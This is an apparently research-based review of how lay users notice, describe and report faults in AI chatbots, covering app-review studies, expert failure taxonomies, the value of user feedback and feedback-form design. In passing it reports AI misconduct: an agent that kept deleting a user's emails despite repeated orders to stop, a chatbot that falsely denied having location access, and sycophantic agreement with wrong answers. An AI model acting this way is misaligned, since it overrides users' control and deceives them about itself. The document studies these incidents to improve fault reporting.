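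Disclaimers had no consistent effect. Depending on the scenario, 50% to 89% of people would seek a second opinion with a disclaimer, compared with 41% to about 88% without one. A chatbot's manner may have more influence. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more if it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong".

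### When the safe answer looks like the faulty one

People judge medical advice partly by what their own doctors do, which can lead them to reject sound answers as well as accept dangerous ones. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, showed 100 people on a campus in Bangalore pairs of chatbot conversations about three illnesses. Both chatbots gave the same diagnosis, but one followed medical guidelines and the other recommended what local doctors often prescribe: antibiotics for a cold, an injection for a tension headache, and an antidiarrhoeal drug for an 18-month-old.

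Overall, 54% of participants preferred the overprescribing chatbot, which was not significantly different from an even split. But 72% of those with no more than a school education preferred it, compared with 36% of those with a degree. Only two of the 100 participants mentioned that antibiotics are inappropriate for viral infections.

Some users complained firmly about the advice that was sound. One said that a chatbot that starts by telling you that you don't need medicine "seems like a scam". Another called it useless because they would have to see another doctor for "some real treatment". Because these users described the supposed fault clearly, a developer might mistake their reports for accurate diagnoses.

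The researchers then added a sentence to the guideline-based advice and showed it to 100 other people. For the child with diarrhoea, they added that antidiarrhoeal drugs work quickly but are not recommended under the age of two. This time, 85% preferred the sound advice. Participants didn't need medical knowledge to choose correctly, because they were told why the other chatbot's treatment was unsuitable. Someone who receives only the dangerous answer doesn't get this explanation.

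### Harm that no single answer shows

In all of these studies, an expert could point to the harmful answer. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where this is difficult or impossible. The researchers collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. They recorded the type of harm and the main failure behind each incident, whether in the technology or in how people and institutions used it, and they discuss three incidents in detail.

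In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images, which then spread through group chats. The students who used the app had no reason to complain, because it had done what they wanted. The girls were harmed by the images but had no output to flag, because they had never used the app.

In another case, a 14-year-old boy formed a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot over several months and then died by suicide. Jiao and colleagues point out that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single message crosses a safety threshold. Someone shown one affectionate message could reasonably call it harmless, and an expert might agree. A parent who noticed the child withdrawing from friends might have better evidence than either of them, even without reading the conversation. Individual exchanges can still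 matter, and the researchers also list the failure to refer users to crisis help when they show signs of self-harm.

In the last case, from 2025, a weapons detection system at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The student could have diagnosed the mistake at once. But Jiao and colleagues consider the error ordinary and attribute its severity to the school's procedure, which didn't require anyone to confirm the alert before an armed response. A report that the system "got it wrong" would be correct but would leave out the procedure that made the error dangerous.

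Across the collection, the main failure was human, organisational or contextual in 779 incidents and technical in 196. These counts are provisional because the coders agreed only moderately on the type of failure (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67). If they are roughly right, a user who looked for a fault only in the chatbot's words would often miss the main failure.

The counts also depend on which incidents become public. Sexualisation was the most frequently recorded specific harm to a child, with 316 incidents, compared with 79 for addiction or compulsive use. Jiao and colleagues warn against reading these counts as a ranking of how common the harms are. Public reports over-represent acute events that can lead to legal action or a news story, relative to harm that builds up slowly or stays private. If half of all sexualisation cases became public, but only one in a hundred cases of addiction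 or compulsive use did, the same counts would represent 632 cases of sexualisation and 7,900 of addiction or compulsive use.

Nobody knows the real proportions, and the study doesn't count unreported harms, so its account of this bias rests on an argument about how harms come to be reported. The argument is plausible because a fake image has a date, a victim and often a suspect, whereas dependence on a chatbot can't be tied to a particular day. The researchers also learned of every incident through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none includes a child's own account.

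The way the researchers classified incidents adds to the imbalance. They assigned each incident a single type of harm to the child, and coded the Character.AI case as physical harm because of how it ended. The months of growing attachment are recorded only in the code for the type of failure.

People may overlook some slow harms even earlier, when they decide what counts as harm. In the ratings that Li and colleagues collected, immediate and tangible dangers raised a request's harm score, while links to psychological or social harm were associated with lower scores. These ratings were of single requests, so they are only loosely comparable to judgments about long relationships with a chatbot. But a teenager who sleeps badly and sees less of their friends after months of talking to a chatbot may not think of this as harm, or connect it with the chatbot.

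## How users' own descriptions line up with expert taxonomies

In app reviews and open survey questions, users describe faults in their own words. They have no list of categories to choose from, so their descriptions show which faults they tell apart on their own. Researchers can compare these descriptions with failure taxonomies, in which experts list and define the kinds of things that go wrong.

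### What app reviewers complain about

Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025), in *My AI is Lying to Me*, collected about 3 million reviews of 90 AI apps, written between 2022 and 2024. They narrowed these down with two keyword searches. The first kept about 350,000 reviews with words such as "bot" or "answer". The second kept about 20,000 that also contained a phrase suggesting an error, such as "wrong info", "made up" or "makes no sense". Two researchers then read 1,000 of the 20,000 and found that 350 clearly described a hallucination. They sorted these into seven types:

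| Type | Share of the 350 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual incorrectness | 38% | A travel guide calls Paris the capital of England |
| Nonsensical or irrelevant output | 25% | Asked for a science-fiction plot, a story generator lists farm animals |
| Fabricated information | 15% | A recipe app invents a spice called "solar-salt" |
| Self-contradiction | 22% for this and the next three together | An event is on Saturday, then on Tuesday |
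| Persona deviation | | A work assistant starts using slang and emojis |
| Visual fabrication | | An avatar has three hands |
| Repetitive output | | A chatbot types "hello" endlessly |

"Hallucination" has a very broad meaning here. An assistant that starts using emojis hasn't stated anything false.

The shares are based on two researchers' labels, and the reviewers themselves might have labelled their complaints differently. The researchers agreed well (a kappa of 0.78), but some of their published examples could fit another type. They filed a dog with five legs under fabricated information rather than visual fabrication, and a poem that repeated "cat" ten times under nonsensical output rather than repetitive output.

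The researchers did not check whether the AI had made a mistake, because they had only the reviews and not the conversations. The claim about Paris needs no checking, but a reviewer who complained of "completely wrong historical dates" may have misremembered the dates. The people in Bangalore who dismissed sound medical advice as a scam could have written equally confident reviews.

The study's headline figure, that 1.75% of the filtered reviews describe hallucinations, is misleading. The researchers read only 1,000 of the 20,000 reviews but divided the 350 reports they confirmed by all 20,000, as if none of the other 19,000 described a hallucination. If the 1,000 were typical, about 7,000 of the 20,000 reviews, or 35%, would describe one.

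It is unclear how typical the reviews read by the researchers were. The paper describes both a random sample from each kind of app and a selection of the 1,000 reviews that scored highest for relevance. If the researchers chose reviews by score, the unread ones would probably contain proportionally fewer reports, and the true share would lie between 1.75% and 35%. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* has since cited 1.75% as the share of AI error reports that concern hallucinations, which the study didn't measure.

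The keyword searches also limit what the study can show about users' language. "Wrong" appeared 150 times in the confirmed reports, "incorrect" 120 times, "false" 95 times and "made up" 70 times, but these words were bound to be common because the researchers had searched for phrases like them. The search would have missed a reviewer who wrote "It told me my train left at nine, but it left at seven", even though that describes the fault precisely. Massenon and colleagues report that their method found 78% of the confirmed reports, but this figure covers only reports among the 1,000 reviews that people read.

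The relevance score also rose for negative wording and for ratings of one or two stars. If the researchers used the score to choose reviews, that helps explain why the confirmed reports averaged 1.8 stars, compared with 3.5 for other reviews that mentioned AI.

### Descriptions collected without error keywords

In *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps*, AlMulla, Assi and Hassan (2026) started with about 2.4 million Google Play reviews, not limited to complaints, written after the apps had gained generative features. They removed the 37% that had three words or fewer, then used GPT-4o-mini to remove another 20% that expressed a feeling without giving a reason or mentioning a feature. This left 1,035,342 reviews of 171 apps, 42% of the original set.

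So most reviewers, happy or unhappy, wrote nothing that would help a developer diagnose a fault. The length rule may also have removed a few short diagnoses, since it would have excluded a review that read only "made this up".

A language model then assigned the remaining reviews to topics, with 91% accuracy in the researchers' best configuration. The topics include AI performance, emotional connection, and content policy and censorship. They describe what a review is about rather than what went wrong, so even a million reviews don't show how often users complain of fabrication.

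The individual reviews are more informative. One user wrote that an image app "showed my dark skined friend as white" in five attempts and called this "really annoying". An expert could classify the fault as a source contradiction, because the output conflicts with the photo the user supplied, or as harmful content, because it may demean the friend. The user's description is detailed enough for an expert to assign both categories, although the user named neither.

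The 63 students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* answered a direct question about hallucinations they had seen. All were in the final year of a computer engineering programme, so they were only partly lay users. Nearly a quarter of their 87 comments about faults concerned wrong or non-existent sources, and invented information was the next most common complaint. Others concerned misplaced confidence, incomplete or overly general answers, ignored instructions, and chatbots that got stuck on a wrong answer, contradicted themselves or gave in to the user.

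These students used "hallucination" for almost anything a chatbot did badly. One complained of "very generic responses" about a product. Another said a chatbot had adopted the student's wrong solution because "it doesn't want to prove you wrong", which is closer to sycophancy. If computer engineers use the word this loosely, a developer can't assume that a "hallucination" reported by the public involved a false statement.

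The two researchers agreed on 87% of the labels for these comments, but this probably overstates how clear the comments were. The second researcher saw the first one's labels and marked whether they were right, which makes agreement more likely than if both had labelled the comments independently.

### Reading the complaint beside the conversation

In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) collected users' conversations, which the app reviews lack. They built a browser extension that lets people submit a ChatGPT conversation with a rating from 1 to 5 and a note on what they wanted and how it went. Over two weeks, 25 college students submitted 194 usable conversations that they considered worth reflecting on.

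Two researchers read each student's notes and then the conversation. They counted a failure only if the notes or the rating suggested that the student hadn't achieved their goal, and found 45:

| Failure | Number | Mean rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the request | 15 | 2.80 |
| Dissatisfaction with no clear cause | 11 | 3.18 |
| Repeated attempts without a usable result | 10 | 2.60 |
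| Factual error or hallucination | 7 | 3.57 |
| Refusal or lack of capability | 1 | 4.00 |
| Missing sources | 1 | 4.00 |

Only 7 of the 45 failures were factual errors, fewer than the misinterpreted requests. One student wrote that ChatGPT "talked in circles and did not consider other possibilities". Massenon and colleagues' keywords would probably not have matched this complaint, although it describes a common frustration.

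In 11 cases the researchers could not name the fault even with the conversation and the notes to refer to. One student had written that the text "still sounded very AI", which may be accurate but doesn't match any category in the researchers' list.

Students who reported factual errors gave higher ratings than those whose requests ChatGPT had misinterpreted, but with only seven such cases, the difference could be due to chance. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that some students noticed only part of the error. Some may have found the answers useful despite the errors. One student rated a long conversation 4 out of 5 but said about 10% of it was inaccurate, including citations. The researchers saw no sign of failure in the conversation, and a developer looking only at the rating would have missed the problem too.

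### Matching phrases to categories

The phrases in this table come from the reviews, the students and the search terms that Massenon and colleagues used. The second column gives the closest expert category, and the third shows what else a user might mean.

| What users write | Closest expert category | What else it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| "wrong information" | Factual incorrectness | An invented fact, an outdated one, or a conflict with a document |
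| "made this up" | Fabrication | A claim missing from the source, or a malformed image |
| "lying" | None of the seven types | A false answer, or a false claim by the system about itself |
| "makes no sense" | Nonsensical output | A logical error, or a correct answer the user can't follow |
| "contradicts itself" | Self-contradiction | Rarely anything else |
| "I ask something and it gives another thing" | Irrelevant output | A misread question or an ignored attachment |
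| "agrees with everything you say" | Sycophancy | Agreement that is justified |
| "really generic" | None of the seven types | A vague request, or a lack of information about the user |

Users' descriptions match expert categories best when the error is fully visible in the output. Anyone can see when a chatbot gives two different days for the same event, and both users and experts would say that it "contradicts itself." "Wrong" usually fits too, but it's so broad that the developer still has to work out what kind of error occurred.

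Users say "made up" about more than fabrication. The phrase appears 70 times in the 350 confirmed reports, but only about 53 of those reports (15%) were classified as fabricated information. If each reviewer who used the phrase used it once, at least 17 of them applied it to something the researchers put in another category.

One student described a similar case, in which a requested summary of a scientific paper contained "fake statistics and references that did not appear in the original text". The student noticed the fault by comparing the summary with the paper, which is how one finds a source contradiction. The researchers classified it as fabrication, which is also reasonable if the model invented the statistics.

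Massenon and colleagues' definition of hallucination includes output that is unfaithful to a source, but none of their seven types is specifically for output that contradicts a source. If a reviewer had complained that an app misreported the notice period in a lease, the researchers would have had to choose between factual incorrectness and fabrication, neither of which fits well. They define factual incorrectness in terms of established facts, and fabrication in terms of things that don't exist or aren't present in the app's context.

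The missing type doesn't prove that users fail to notice such conflicts. Reviewers may not have mentioned them, or the researchers may have put them under other headings. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants described source contradiction clearly without having a name for it.

"Lying" is harder to match to an expert category because it implies intent, which users can't see. Massenon and colleagues listed the search term "bot is lying" under a heading for confusion and distrust, which is not one of their seven final types. An automatic analysis of the confirmed reports grouped "lie" with "made up", "invented" and "not real", so some reviewers probably meant fabrication.

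A user who accuses a chatbot of lying may be objecting to something other than a wrong answer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe Snapchat's chatbot telling a user that it had no access to their location, then naming the nearest McDonald's. The user could fairly call this lying, even though the restaurant's address may have been correct. A developer who treated the report as a complaint about a wrong answer would look for the wrong problem.

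Some expert categories have no everyday name because they describe a cause. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts assessed answers about scholarly papers. One of their categories is retrieval failure, which most often appeared when the system claimed information was unavailable although the paper contained it. A user is unlikely to call this "retrieval failure", but could easily write "It says the paper doesn't mention the sample size, but it's on page 4".

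We can learn little from the app reviews about how users describe manipulation or harm, because Massenon and colleagues searched for words about falsehood and confusion. Someone who felt pressured by a chatbot might write "pushy" or "creepy", and neither word is among the published example search terms. A useful study of these complaints would need to start with a random sample of reviews, since even trained coders often disagree about whether a reply is manipulative.

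### What users would need to know to apply expert categories

Some expert taxonomies classify AI failures by the damage they cause, while others classify them by what went wrong in the system or between the system and its user. Whether a user can choose the right category depends on which kind of taxonomy they are given.

Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) sort by harm in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*. They wanted the general public to be able to use their taxonomy, which comes from AIAAIC. AIAAIC also runs a public collection of more than 1,500 AI incidents and issues. The taxonomy groups 69 specific harms into nine types: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental.

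The working group tested the list in nine rounds, producing over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents and revising definitions when people disagreed. According to the paper, members of the public reviewed the list, but nobody outside the working group had tested it, so whether ordinary users can apply it remains unknown.

Users can rarely establish an actual harm from the output alone. A tenant who reads "You can leave with one month's notice" loses money only later, when the landlord demands rent for the second month. Annotators can mark a harm on the list as potential, so a tenant who knows that the sentence is wrong could report potential financial harm. An insulted user could report their own distress immediately. Identifying environmental damage or harm to political institutions would require information that no single answer contains.

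In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 publicly reported incidents, recording harms separately from the failures behind them. They assigned each incident up to two harms and as many failures as applied. When lawyers presented AI-generated falsehoods in court, for example, the researchers recorded both a hallucination by the system and improper use by the person who had failed to check its output. A reader of the false text could report the hallucination, but could not report the improper use without knowing how the lawyer had used the text.

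Of their 14 kinds of failure, users could most easily identify three from the output:

- hallucination (56 incidents), if they can check the claim
- failure of common sense (2 incidents)
- failure to meet contextual norms, such as producing gibberish (36 incidents)

Together these apply to at most 94 of the 499 incidents, or 19%. Most of the others concern how someone built, released or used the system. Malicious use alone accounts for 198, and usually harmed people who hadn't used the system themselves. (These are counts of public reports, which over-represent sudden and sensational events.)

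For false output, this expert list is no more precise than an ordinary complaint. Li and colleagues define hallucination as false, misleading or inaccurate claims presented as facts, and they don't separate invented claims from claims that contradict a source. A user who writes "this is wrong" has given almost all the information needed to choose that category. A user who adds "the page you linked says 14 days" has also identified a contradiction with a source, which the category doesn't record.

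Wang and colleagues sort by what broke down between a person and an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for someone, sometimes without asking at each step. They studied 695 incidents, from ordinary chatbot conversations to agents that deleted files, and found 12 kinds of breakdown. An incident could involve several. The last column below is inferred from their definitions:

| Breakdown | Incidents | Could the user tell from the output? |
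|---|---|---|
| Unclear role of the agent | 88 | Not if the system passes as a person |
| Unclear origin of information | 224 | Partly: a missing source is visible, a false one isn't |
| Limited view of what the agent is doing | 38 | No |
| Insufficient control | 81 | No, only by trying to redirect it |
| Going beyond the request | 261 | Often, by comparing the result with the request |
| Undetected failure | 152 | No, by definition |
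| No time to intervene | 60 | Only by knowing when the action happened |
| Failed attempt to stop or hand over | 42 | No, only by making the attempt |
| No effective repair | 42 | No, only by trying to undo the damage |
| Behaviour drifting over time | 56 | Only by comparing it with earlier behaviour |
| Authority extended beyond its purpose | 44 | Rarely |
| Unhealthy dependence | 54 | No |

Users are better placed to apply this list than the last column suggests, because they know what happened before and after the output. In one incident, an agent began deleting a woman's emails and continued despite her repeated commands to stop. She said, "I couldn't stop it from my phone." In everyday words, she accurately described a failed intervention that the list of deleted emails would not have revealed.

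Expert lists can also put the same fault under different headings. Wang and colleagues describe a student who asked an image generator to make her portrait look more professional. It lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. They classed this as going beyond the request. A list of harms might class it as discrimination, and a list of output errors as a conflict with the original photo. If the student chose one of these headings and an expert chose another, their disagreement would be weak evidence of how well she understood the fault.

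The problem is worse if each failure can have only one label. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) examined a taxonomy of reasoning failures that its researchers had applied to 12 language models in 11 languages. About half of the failures (50.1%) fitted more than one category. The researchers had run their tests in a fixed order and kept the first label that applied. Swapping two tests changed the most common category for 11 of the 12 models. Across all the orders that made a difference, the share of failures labelled "Collapse" varied by about 50 percentage points.

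Massenon and colleagues' seven types overlap too. A spice that doesn't exist is both fabricated and factually incorrect, so the 38% and 15% partly depend on which type the researchers chose in such cases. The types are still useful, but small differences between their shares aren't meaningful.

Teaching users the expert categories may not solve the problem. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), people read descriptions of the kinds of question that a model tends to answer well or badly, then predicted where it would fail. Before the lesson, they expected it to fail on 16 questions about moral scenarios. Afterwards they expected it to fail on 3, apparently because they thought these questions matched a description of sociology questions, which the model tended to answer well. Users who learn a definition of "fabrication" could misapply it in the same way, for example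 to every number they can't find.

### How much a good description helps

Imprecise reports may still be worth collecting if they help a model correct its answers. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether feedback helps by asking models to improve faulty answers with and without it.

The researchers took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, then planted four kinds of error, producing 2,000 faulty answers: it reversed cause and effect, left out a crucial detail, swapped one name or number for another, or inverted a logical condition. In one answer, it removed the condition from a database command, so the command would delete every user account instead of only the inactive ones.

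Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three versions of the feedback a user might give. One said only that something was wrong, another said what was wrong, and the third explained how to fix it. Two models then tried to improve the answers: Gemini 3 Flash itself and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether they had fixed the planted error:

| Errors fixed | No feedback | "Something is wrong" | What is wrong | How to fix it |
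|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 89.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.8% |

(The researchers tried the two weaker kinds of feedback on a smaller set of answers. In their main results, Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7% of the errors without feedback and 77.9% with the full explanation.)

For both models, being told only that there was an error gave about a third of the benefit of the full explanation. Being told what the error was gave about half of the benefit for the smaller model and 70% for the larger one. These results support collecting vague complaints and, more strongly, helping users describe the fault, even when they don't know the solution.

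However, the title overstates the case, because Gemini 3 Flash fixed most of the planted errors without feedback. It left about 274 of the 2,000 unfixed, and feedback helped it fix 205 that it had otherwise missed. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also had trouble recognising these errors. When it compared two revisions and only one had fixed the error, it preferred the correct one 54.6% of the time. So feedback was most useful for errors that the models had trouble finding or judging themselves.

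This experiment measures the value of correct feedback, because the model that wrote the feedback had also planted the error and had its exact location. Ordinary users often don't know where the error is, and if they complain about a part of the answer that was right, a model that follows the complaint could make the answer worse.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested models on 1,000 cases from real conversations in which users had objected to an answer. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the complaint in 89% of cases with the user's feedback and 70% without it. Qwen3-8B resolved 53% with the feedback and 26% without it.

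These gains are harder to interpret. The researchers had no independent record of what was wrong with the answers, so they counted a revision as successful if it did what the user asked. A model that can read the complaint has an advantage by this measure, even if the complaint is mistaken. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged these cases poorly, agreeing with human annotators at a kappa of only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

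Much of the feedback from real users was also about personal preference. The researchers had a model remove complaints that wouldn't apply to everyone asking the same question, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan after the chatbot had already answered. Only 47.9% of the feedback remained. The removed feedback could help a chatbot serve the user who gave it but would be misleading as a report of a fault.

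### When users go looking for faults

All the descriptions so far came from people who encountered a fault while doing something else, or who recalled one later. In a user-led audit, people test a system deliberately, so they have time to compare outputs and can choose subjects they know well.

*WeAudit* (2025) gave people a tool for finding bias and other harms in image generators. It showed the results of two requests side by side and kept a history of earlier ones. Of the 164 reports participants submitted, 74% compared outputs from different requests. A user who asks for doctors and nurses several times may notice that all the doctors are men, a pattern that a single picture can't reveal. People who work on generative AI in industry found the reports specific enough to act on.

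Personal knowledge can also help lay users spot errors that an AI researcher might miss. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025), a teenager who knew about sharks tested an AI system on facts about particular kinds of shark and on how it depicted them. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) notes that users have found harms specific to their communities that researchers had overlooked. It also warns that audits based on people's reports can miss harms that develop through the way someone uses a personalised system, because these audits depend on people feeling that something is wrong.

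These audits show that lay people can find real faults and describe them usefully, but they don't show what share of all the faults lay people find. A practitioner who calls a report useful hasn't checked how many problems the user missed, or whether an expert testing the same system would have found the same problems as the user.

Ojewale and colleagues' collection of conversations and notes would suit such a comparison. They counted only the failures that students signalled, so their results don't show what the students missed. Experts could read the same conversations without the notes and list the faults they find. The notes might still contain faults that the experts missed. For example, one student reported that some of ChatGPT's section numbers came from an older edition. An expert who didn't know which edition the student was using would have no reason to object to them.

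## How AI feedback forms shape the category users pick

A user who has noticed a fault and can describe it still has to fit the description into a form. The usual design has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below the answer. Clicking thumbs-down opens a box with preset reasons and a space for comments. Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, a guide for designers of web applications, describes this design and allows either checkboxes, which accept several reasons, or radio buttons, which accept only one.

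*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between academic researchers and the online marketplace eBay, examined the forms people use to report problems with AI outputs. The researchers inspected 40 products with generative AI features, of which 8 had no feedback mechanism as of March 2025. Then 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and legal staff, each evaluated the forms of three products against 11 usability criteria. Finally, the researchers built a prototype form and watched 13 eBay users try it. Each user thought aloud while reporting an assigned scenario, such as a biased, inaccurate or offensive answer.

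The test scenarios described what had gone wrong, so users did not have to notice the fault themselves. This makes it easier to see what the form contributed to any confusion.

### What the main chatbots offer

The table below shows how users of three chatbots could give feedback in 2026. It draws on OpenAI help pages, Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* and Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*. The description of Claude's thumbs-down form comes from *How to give negative feedback on a response in Claude.ai*, a walkthrough by the software vendor Guideflow, which is a weaker source than the others.

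| Chatbot | After thumbs-down | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A list of issues that includes "Safety or Legal concern" | A web form for content that may break the law or OpenAI's terms |
| Gemini | Optional reasons that include "Offensive / Unsafe", and a comment | "Report legal issue" in a separate menu |
| Claude | A dropdown list of issue types, and a comment | Email for safety issues, and a form for content that breaks the law or Anthropic's policies |

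The help pages list only some of the presets, but even these show that the same fault can be reported under different headings. If an answer said "You can ignore the warning about the gas alarm", a ChatGPT user could report it under the same heading as a copyright complaint, and a Gemini user under the same heading as an insult. A Claude user who followed Anthropic's instructions for safety issues would send an email. The three companies' counts of "unsafe" answers would therefore not be comparable.

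A tenant reporting the invented Tenants' Early Exit Act could also pick the wrong category. They might reasonably call a false statement about the law a "legal concern", although that category is probably meant for content that breaks the law.

Google and Anthropic both recommend the thumbs-down button for reporting false answers. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* tells users to click it when they see a hallucination. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* recommends it for "unhelpful" responses. But a false answer can seem helpful, so a user who took that word literally might not click.

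### Finding the way in

In the eBay tests, users readily chose thumbs-down for unhelpful or irrelevant answers. When the scenario seemed more serious, such as a potentially harmful answer, some passed over the thumbs at first. Some of these users searched the menus for a report option or a link to customer support, while others wanted to tell the chatbot directly because they expected a conversation to allow more detail. Users who saw the thumbs as a simple vote were especially likely to look for another option.

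If some of these users give up, thumbs-down data will underrepresent serious problems. Even if they all report them another way, the company has to combine the two sets of reports to see the true proportion of serious to minor problems.

Adding a second way to report problems can confuse users. When Frik and colleagues put a flag beside the thumbs, some users couldn't tell how it differed from thumbs-down. Some existing menus offered both "Send Feedback" and "Report Violation", or just "Report". In its Workspace apps, Google separates general feedback on Gemini from reports of abuse such as spam or fraud, yet its instructions for reporting abuse also mention inaccurate responses. Frik and colleagues recommend making the thumbs the main way to report every kind of problem, with "Report a problem" in a menu for people who don't think a thumb is serious enough.

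Users also disagreed about what they were rating. Even when the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons appeared below a single piece of generated text, some users thought they were rating that text and others the whole feature. They disagreed more when the AI had produced both text and a set of recommended products. A user could correctly object to a recommendation and have the complaint recorded against a paragraph that had nothing wrong with it.

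### Choosing a preset

The prototype offered eight presets. The table shows the wordings that caused trouble there, along with one pair from existing products:

| Preset | What happened | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "Irrelevant" and "inaccurate" (existing products) | Expert evaluators found them hard to tell apart | None |
| "Inaccurate or unrealistic" | Many users found "misleading" more widely applicable than "unrealistic" | None |
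| "Stereotyping or bias" | Some users weren't sure how it applied; those who chose it also chose "Offensive or inappropriate" | "Offensive or biased" |
| "Harmful or unsafe" | Users thought mainly of physical danger, and didn't choose it without "Offensive or inappropriate" | "Inappropriate or harmful" |
| "Legal or copyright issue" and "Privacy issue" | Users doubted that they could judge a violation | "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue" |
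| "Not what I was looking for" | Several users found it vague and thought thumbs-down already said as much | More specific problems, such as "Left out important info" |

The evaluators' trouble telling "irrelevant" from "inaccurate" is understandable. Suppose a tenant asks how much notice they must give and the chatbot states the landlord's notice period. The number may be correct for landlords, so the answer is irrelevant, but it is inaccurate if the tenant reads it as a reply to the question. Since even people who work on such products struggle with the distinction, developers shouldn't read much into a small difference between the counts for the two categories.

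Users understood the word "unsafe", but more narrowly than the researchers intended, so they might not think of it for harassment or bullying. The gas alarm sentence fits the word's everyday meaning well.

Many forms have no obvious place to report omissions, such as a lease summary that leaves out the gas warning. A "Left out important info" option would cover these. Most users who saw category lists tailored to a particular feature found them more relevant than the general list, but a company that uses different lists for different features can't easily compare results across them.

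### One reason or several

When the prototype showed the presets as rounded buttons, most users either weren't sure whether they could select more than one or wrongly assumed they couldn't. Checkboxes made it clearer that they could choose several, but some users were still unsure. In some existing products, the form accepted only one.

When some users think they can tick only one box, the counts can be misleading even if every user diagnoses the fault correctly. Suppose 100 people report an answer that is both false and dangerous, and all of them recognise both problems. 60 think they can tick only one box and choose "inaccurate", while the other 40 tick both "inaccurate" and "harmful". The developer sees 100 reports of inaccuracy and 40 of harm. If the developer assumes that users who left "harmful" empty judged the answer harmless, that assumption will be wrong for 60 of them.

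Frik and colleagues recommend adding "Choose all that apply". The instruction is cheap, but they don't report testing whether it solves the problem.

### Comments and submission

A comment can make up for a badly chosen preset if the user writes one. The prototype's comment box was labeled "Do you have any other feedback? (Optional)", which led some users to think it was only for problems missing from the list. Someone who had ticked "inaccurate" would then have no reason to add that the lease gives two months. That detail would reveal a source contradiction, and in tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, models corrected more errors when they were told what was wrong. The recommended wording replaces "other feedback" with "additional comments".

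Several users thought the company was more likely to act on a report that had both a preset to help sort it and a comment to add detail. Some suggested making the presets compulsory. The researchers advise against this because people who don't want to explain may leave without even sending the thumbs-down. Compulsory presets would also make users guess when they don't know what kind of fault they have found or when their problem isn't on the list.

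Mistakes are hard to correct after the user sends the form. Some existing forms submit the report as soon as the user clicks a preset. The prototype showed an "Unsend" link for six seconds, but many users didn't notice it until the researchers pointed it out.

Most users didn't expect to be able to report the same answer twice, so the researchers recommend accepting one report per answer and then disabling the thumbs buttons. This rule is clear, but it suits faults that users understand immediately. A tenant who ticks "inaccurate" today and learns tomorrow that the act cited in the answer doesn't exist could not update the report. The researchers leave an editing option for future work.

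### When the fault has no preset

The lists in existing products always covered output quality, such as relevance or accuracy. They only sometimes covered harm, bias and offensive content, and in some products users had to click past the top level to find these options. Users who don't see such an option may not realise the company wants to hear about the problem.

Suppose 100 tenants object to the manipulative line "Clever tenants sign today", and the form offers "inaccurate", "irrelevant", "offensive or unsafe" and "other". Perhaps 50 close the form, 20 tick "inaccurate", 20 tick "other" and 10 tick "offensive or unsafe". The company's statistics then contain no reports of manipulation and 20 reports of inaccuracy about a sentence with no factual error. Unless somebody reads the comments, the company can't distinguish a problem missing from the form from one that never occurs.

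A feedback form's list of reasons can leave it unclear what users objected to. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) covers conversations with an earlier chatbot from August to November 2022. Users gave a thumbs-down to 2.2% of the chatbot's messages. Nearly half of these ratings were for nonsensical responses and 39% for off-topic ones, with the rest for inappropriate responses or other reasons. The breakdown has no separate figure for false statements, so it can't show how often users objected to them.

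Adding a preset also changes the statistics. In *ChatGPT-4 defaults to lazy*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user noticed that the thumbs-down form had gained an option for reporting a lazy model. The count for a new option starts at zero and can only rise, however the model behaves. Some users presumably reported the same problem under other options before, so those counts may fall. The new option also won't be clear to everyone. The eBay evaluators gave "Being lazy" as an example of unclear wording.

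Frik and colleagues suggest moving popular presets to the top and rewording or removing rarely used ones. They make an exception for categories such as bias and harm, which can matter even if few people use them. The exception is sensible, because a category may have a low count if the problem is rare, the label is unclear, or users looked for a different form. Moving popular presets up could also make them more popular simply because people see them first.

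### Merging categories

With the proposed "Offensive or biased" category, users would not have to separate offensive outputs from biased ones, a distinction that some found difficult. This is an improvement for someone who just wants to report an ugly stereotype, but it is less helpful to a team that has to track bias.

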